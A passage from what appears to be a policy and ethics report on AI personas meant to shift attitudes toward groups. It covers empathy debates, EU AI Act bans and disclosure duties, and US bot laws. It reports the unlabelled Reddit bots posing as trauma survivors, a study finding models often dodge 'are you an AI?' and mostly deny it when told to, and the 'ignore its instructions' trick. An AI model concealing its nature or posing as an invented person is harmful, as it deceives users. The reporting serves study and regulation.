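The children in Noggle's example about Rwanda were real. An invented refugee can give users a true belief, that people who fled the war in Sudan have suffered terribly, and a false one, that the speaker has suffered too. By Noggle's standard, pity for the speaker is out of place if it rests on the false belief, but concern for actual refugees is not. Users who know the speaker is invented can feel that concern without believing anything false.

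An emotional appeal from a fictional speaker can be legitimate if the suffering it describes is real and people know the speaker is fictional. El-Sayed and colleagues note that emotions can contribute to good deliberation, so an appeal isn't manipulative just because it makes someone sad. The story also has to present the problem in proportion. A builder who can invent events will be tempted to choose the most harrowing ones, and users may then mistake an extreme case for a typical one.

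The encyclopedia describes a stricter condition from the political theorist Keith Dowding, who would bar persuaders in a democracy from appealing to emotions they don't share. Taken literally, this would rule out any persona that says it is frightened, if language models feel no fear. It makes more sense to apply the condition to the builder, who can share the concern that the persona arouses.

The encyclopedia gives drama as an example of playing on people's emotions without doing anything wrong, probably because audiences know what they have come for. The same reasoning can excuse a labelled persona in an interactive story or a classroom exercise. It is weaker for a persona in a news app, because someone checking an election result hasn't come for drama.

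Documentary re-enactment is a closer comparison for AI personas than fiction, because it makes claims about real events. When an actor plays a survivor in a documentary, viewers know they are watching an actor, but they expect the events to have happened. A critic can compare the scene with the survivor's testimony and complain if the film has changed it. Re-enactment is acceptable because the staging is obvious and there is a record to check it against.

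Few personas are both recognisably artificial and based on a record of real people's experiences. GroupEnvoy came close, because it drew on real students' discussions and had to say when it went beyond them. The refugee avatar Amina is recognisably artificial, but its escape story belongs to no identifiable person. The Reddit accounts weren't labelled as AI and had no such record behind them. A builder could also combine several people's experiences and tell users that no one person lived through all of them. That would be honest at the start, but unlike an actor with a script, a chatbot has to answer follow-up questions, and every detail it improvises takes it further from the record.

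A first-person voice may still have some influence on users when a persona is clearly labelled. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues' (2026) review of the ethics of making chatbots seem human cites a long line of research showing that people apply social habits to machines they know aren't human. Phrases such as "I feel" may therefore affect users who have read and understood the label. The 22 ethical studies in the review mostly focus on risks such as deception. They rarely connect measured effects to specific design advice, so they offer builders little guidance on how often to remind users that a persona is invented.

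### Whether empathy is the right goal

All of this assumes that more empathy would be good if a builder could produce it honestly. The psychologist Paul Bloom disagrees in *Against Empathy* (2016) and argues for what he calls rational compassion. By empathy he means feeling another person's pain. He distinguishes this from understanding what someone thinks and from compassion, which he describes as a more distanced kindness and concern (*The dark side of empathy*, Yale Alumni Magazine).

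His main complaint is that empathy favours the wrong people. The American Scholar's *Feeling No Pain* summarises his argument that empathy puts the suffering of particular individuals ahead of that of large numbers of unnamed people. People easily feel for a baby who has fallen down a well. In an interview with Guernica, he says empathy leads people to give far more to someone familiar, or from their own country or group, than to a stranger. He also worries that feeling for victims can feed a desire for revenge.

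These objections apply to personas. Amina is one articulate refugee with a face and a name, but a camp may hold thousands of people who are less appealing or whose needs are harder to put into a story. A user who feels for Amina might support whatever would have helped it. They might also come to hate the people it says it fled from, and a feeling thermometer about refugees wouldn't measure that.

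If Bloom is right, a persona should help people understand a group without trying to make them feel its pain. The Republican persona may already be closer to this, since its effect seems to come mainly from information. AI deep canvassing is a harder case for his view, because a concrete story about an immigrant predicted attitude change and information alone did not.

Peterson replies in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?* that empathy is a virtue, not a fixed trait. He accepts that it sometimes contributes to partial and unfair behaviour, but still thinks it important in moral life. If empathy is a virtue, people can presumably learn to exercise it better, and a persona could help by directing it to those they usually ignore. Empathy with an outgroup would then counteract the bias towards one's own group that Bloom criticises. This partly answers the charge of favouritism, but it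 doesn't remove the preference for one vivid person over many unseen ones.

The disagreement depends partly on whether people would care about strangers without first feeling something for them. In *Understanding Does Not Require Feeling*, his final response to critics in Boston Review, Bloom calls it "almost surely mistaken" to think that compassion and empathy cannot be separated. Researchers could investigate this with two labelled personas that give the same facts, with only one persona telling an emotional story. They could then ask users to divide real money between one named refugee and a programme that helps many, and measure users' feelings towards both refugees and the group the named refugee fled.

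## What do laws and platform rules require of AI personas?

In the European Union, a company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. In the United States, the duty depends on the state and the chatbot's purpose. Neither has a general rule that a persona must reveal its aim or portray its group accurately.

### The EU ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The table lists the ban's elements as worded in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and applies them to an unlabelled account that poses as a survivor of assault.

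| Element | What has to be true | The fake survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The AI uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met |
| Material distortion | The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so they take one they would not otherwise have taken | Unclear |
| Significant harm | That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, another person or a group | Usually not met |

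All three elements must be present, with a plausible causal link between them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information in a way that deceives people and undermines their free choice. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the deception, for example when a chatbot learned to manipulate people during training. This matters for personas because they improvise much of what they tell people.

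Material distortion is harder to establish. The Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, but the Act also requires that the interference lead to a decision. Someone who feels colder toward refugees after reading an invented story may never act on that feeling.

The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's objectives and gives people accurate information. A labelled Republican bot that hides its aim of making Democrats feel warmer toward Republicans doesn't quite fit the description of lawful persuasion. But it would be illegal only if it also distorted a decision and caused significant harm.

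### Whether a change of attitude counts as harm

A change of attitude toward a group is probably not significant harm by itself. The Commission's guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and give less weight to brief, reversible effects. If Democrats felt warmer toward Republicans but the effect mostly faded within a week, it would hardly qualify, even if some of them resented how it came about.

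Hostility is a more serious case because it can harm people outside the conversation. The Act explicitly covers harm to another person or group, so refugees could be the victims of a chatbot they never talked to. However, the Commission's examples, such as a chatbot that encourages violence against minorities, involve much more than dislike.

The best argument for counting attitudes is that if a persona made millions of people slightly more hostile to refugees, some of them might refuse a refugee a job or a flat. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider scale and cumulative effects. But an authority would still need evidence that the persona was likely to change such decisions, and existing experiments don't provide it.

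The AI persona posing as a survivor could also harm the person it talks to. Someone who tells it about a real assault and is seriously distressed to learn it was an AI would have a stronger case than someone whose opinion shifted by a few points.

A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation. The Commission says this ban may protect migrants and refugees, and gives the example of a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them toward extremism. The ban protects refugees as users of a chatbot, but doesn't stop a chatbot from portraying them badly.

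The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's bans aren't binding, so courts may read the bans differently. The Commission favours a narrow reading because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, found no announced enforcement of any of them.

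### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm COBALT, amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed other deadlines but not this one. According to EY, generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to label their output, which now applies to them too.

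The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the disclosure duty to AI companions, avatars and bots on social networks. An exception applies when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would notice that they are dealing with an AI. An AI-run account that writes like everyone else on a debate forum would not qualify.

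The Commission also expects AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, to disclose whom they act for. With that disclosure, Reddit users would have known who was behind the bots as well as that they were bots. But Article 50 itself mentions only telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and a court might decide that the Commission's guidelines go too far.

The duty covers direct interaction with an AI, so it may not apply to a persona if a person reads each AI-written comment and posts it under their own account. The Commission exempts replies only if people have properly reviewed and sent them, and warns that the possibility of human review is not enough. The Reddit researchers said they reviewed every comment, but a semi-automated account posted them. The distinction makes little difference to readers, because an invented trauma is false whether a person or a program posts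 it.

Article 50 also generally requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI made them. Text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Individuals acting purely privately are also exempt, and the Commission's examples include people who spread deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity.

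### The research exemption

The AI Act exempts systems that people build and use only for scientific research. For example, the Commission says that researchers testing whether people can tell a talking AI from a human don't have to disclose the AI. Its 2025 guidelines also allow research into how people respond to deceptive AI, despite the Act's ban on deceptive techniques.

It is debatable whether the exemption would cover another experiment like the one on Reddit. The researchers built their accounts for a study, but they ran them on general-purpose models and used them to argue with the public. A second exemption, for work done before a product reaches the market, does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a way to check whether a system complies with the law. Most psychology experiments have a different purpose, so they may not count as such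 testing.

The question of whether the exemption applied did not arise for most of the original experiment, because the ban took effect only about six weeks before the experiment ended and the disclosure duty came much later. If the exemption applies to a future study, research ethics and data protection law have to protect the people in it. The exemption ends when someone puts the same persona in a news app for ordinary use.

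### Guesses about ethnicity and politics

For some of the Reddit replies, a model guessed people's ethnicity and political orientation from their posts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to personal data that reveal either. An organisation may use such data only if an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that people have clearly made public themselves, and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards.

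These rules apply even when the information is only a guess. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that they cover sensitive facts that someone can deduce from other data, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that they apply whether or not the information is correct. Using a model to label someone a conservative can therefore break the law even if the label is wrong.

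The best defence for profiling Reddit users is that they posted in public. That defence is fairly strong for someone who writes "as a lifelong conservative", but weak for someone whose ethnicity a model inferred from posts about food and family. The GDPR protects only people whom someone could reasonably identify, but a hundred posts will often contain enough clues to identify a person whose username hides who they are. The regulation can apply to organisations outside the EU, such as a Swiss university, if they monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

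The GDPR does much less for the group a persona portrays. It protects the data of real individuals, so it does not cover an invented refugee. If a European developer built a persona from recorded discussions, as GroupEnvoy did in Japan, the people in the recordings would have rights over their own data, but the rest of the group would have no rights over the recordings.

### American disclosure laws

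California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, in force since July 2019, bans undisclosed bots only when the operator intends to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity and deceive them about the content of the communication. The purpose must also be to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. A bot posing as a refugee to argue for a ballot measure could fall under the law, but one that only tries to make people kinder to refugees would not.

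California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and people injured by a violation can sue. The law probably doesn't cover a single ten-minute conversation with a Republican persona, but it might cover an app that brings the same persona back every week in the hope of a more lasting effect.

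Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Maine's 2025 law requires disclosure when a chatbot used in trade and commerce could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, which could include passing off a persona as a satisfied customer.

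These American laws mainly protect customers, voters and people who form relationships with a chatbot. An undisclosed persona used only to change how people feel about a group can easily fall outside all of them.

### What Reddit and AI developers forbid

Reddit's sitewide rules forbid impersonating an individual or an entity in a misleading way. This rule does not clearly cover an account that poses as an invented Black man or abuse survivor, because the account impersonates no particular person. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView set that forum's stricter ban on undisclosed AI.

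AI developers' policies deal more directly with bots that pass as human:

- OpenAI's 2025 usage policies restrict false online engagement and require disclosure when people interact with an automated system, according to Jaidka and Ahmed.
- Anthropic's 2025 usage policy requires chatbots for consumers to disclose that they are AI.
- Google's policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids impersonating an individual or claiming that only a human created AI-generated content, if the purpose is to deceive.
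- Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 forbids presenting the model's output as human-made.

The Reddit researchers used Llama 3.1 for some of their comments, so they seem to have broken Meta's rule. But these policies are mainly agreements between a developer and its customers. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but the people who were deceived usually have no say. The developer can do even less once someone downloads a model such as Llama 3.1 and runs it on their own computers.

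Rules on impersonation also tend to protect specific individuals, so they do little to stop a clearly labelled bot from misrepresenting a group such as Muslims or Republicans.

### Whether an AI admits what it is

If a persona isn't labelled as AI, people may try to find out for themselves whether it is AI. *REALITYTEST* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) studied how they do this and how AI models respond. In a survey of 503 people in Britain, 62.6% had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The researchers used respondents' accounts and 50 Reddit discussions to write realistic scenarios, including scams, dating and AI companionship.

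They then asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say next to find out whether their partner was an AI. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French.

| What people did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Asked directly whether the partner was an AI or a human | 30.9% |
| Asked about the partner's life, such as whether they were married | 18.0% |
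| Asked for something an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call | 10.7% |
| Tried a known trick, such as telling it to ignore its instructions | 3.2% |
| Did not ask about identity in any of these ways | 37.3% |

Asking about the partner's life is a poor test of a persona, because a model can invent a marriage. People were less likely to ask directly in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence. Someone talking to a supposed abuse survivor may well hold back for the same reason. The last row is harder to interpret, since some participants misunderstood the task.

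The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. They counted only clear admissions, so a model that dodged the question failed even if it never claimed to be human. Text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest and GPT-5.1 at 86%. Speech models did so between 10% and 57% of the time.

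GPT-4o, which played the first Republican persona in the experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues, acknowledged being an AI only 13% of the time, so their revised prompt was a sensible precaution.

Among text models, the wording of the question explained 26% of the variation in answers, while the choice of model explained 18%. A company that tests its persona only by typing "Are you an AI?" could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

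Telling models never to say they were AI suppressed most admissions. Among the three best text models and the three best speech models, admission rates fell to between 3% and 27%, compared with 52% to 78% when they had only a role to play. Claude Opus 4.6 admitted being AI nearly 90% of the time without a role, but less than 5% of the time under this instruction. Newer models may be less likely to follow such an instruction.

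None of the roles represented a member of a social group like those in the prejudice experiments, so the rates may differ for such personas. The results still support the EU's decision to make providers tell users they are dealing with an AI without waiting to be asked. Many users won't ask, and the builder can influence the answer given to those who do.

### What a label leaves out

Labeling the account as AI would have prevented the worst deception on Reddit, but it would not have revealed that the account was part of a persuasion experiment. It might not have made users harder to persuade either, since experiments on whether labels do this have had mixed results.

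Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules alone can't deal with such accounts, and want auditors to examine how an AI makes itself seem credible. For example, an auditor could check how often a refugee persona cites real sources or invents personal experience. Such audits would be useful for personas in popular apps, but an auditor can't examine a covert account that nobody has found.

A law could also require builders to state a persona's aim. The GDPR already requires organisations to tell people who is responsible for their data and how it will be used, but a company can describe the use as "providing the service" and leave out that the service is meant to improve users' opinion of refugees. A better notice would name the attitude the builder hopes to change and who is paying for the persona, though some builders would write something vague, such as "promoting understanding".

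Accuracy is harder to regulate. To punish an inaccurate Republican persona, a public authority would have to decide what Republicans think, and a government might use that power against portrayals it disliked. Requiring builders to publish what they based the persona on and how its answers compare with those of real members would be safer. Group members and critics could then challenge the portrayal without the state having to approve an official version.
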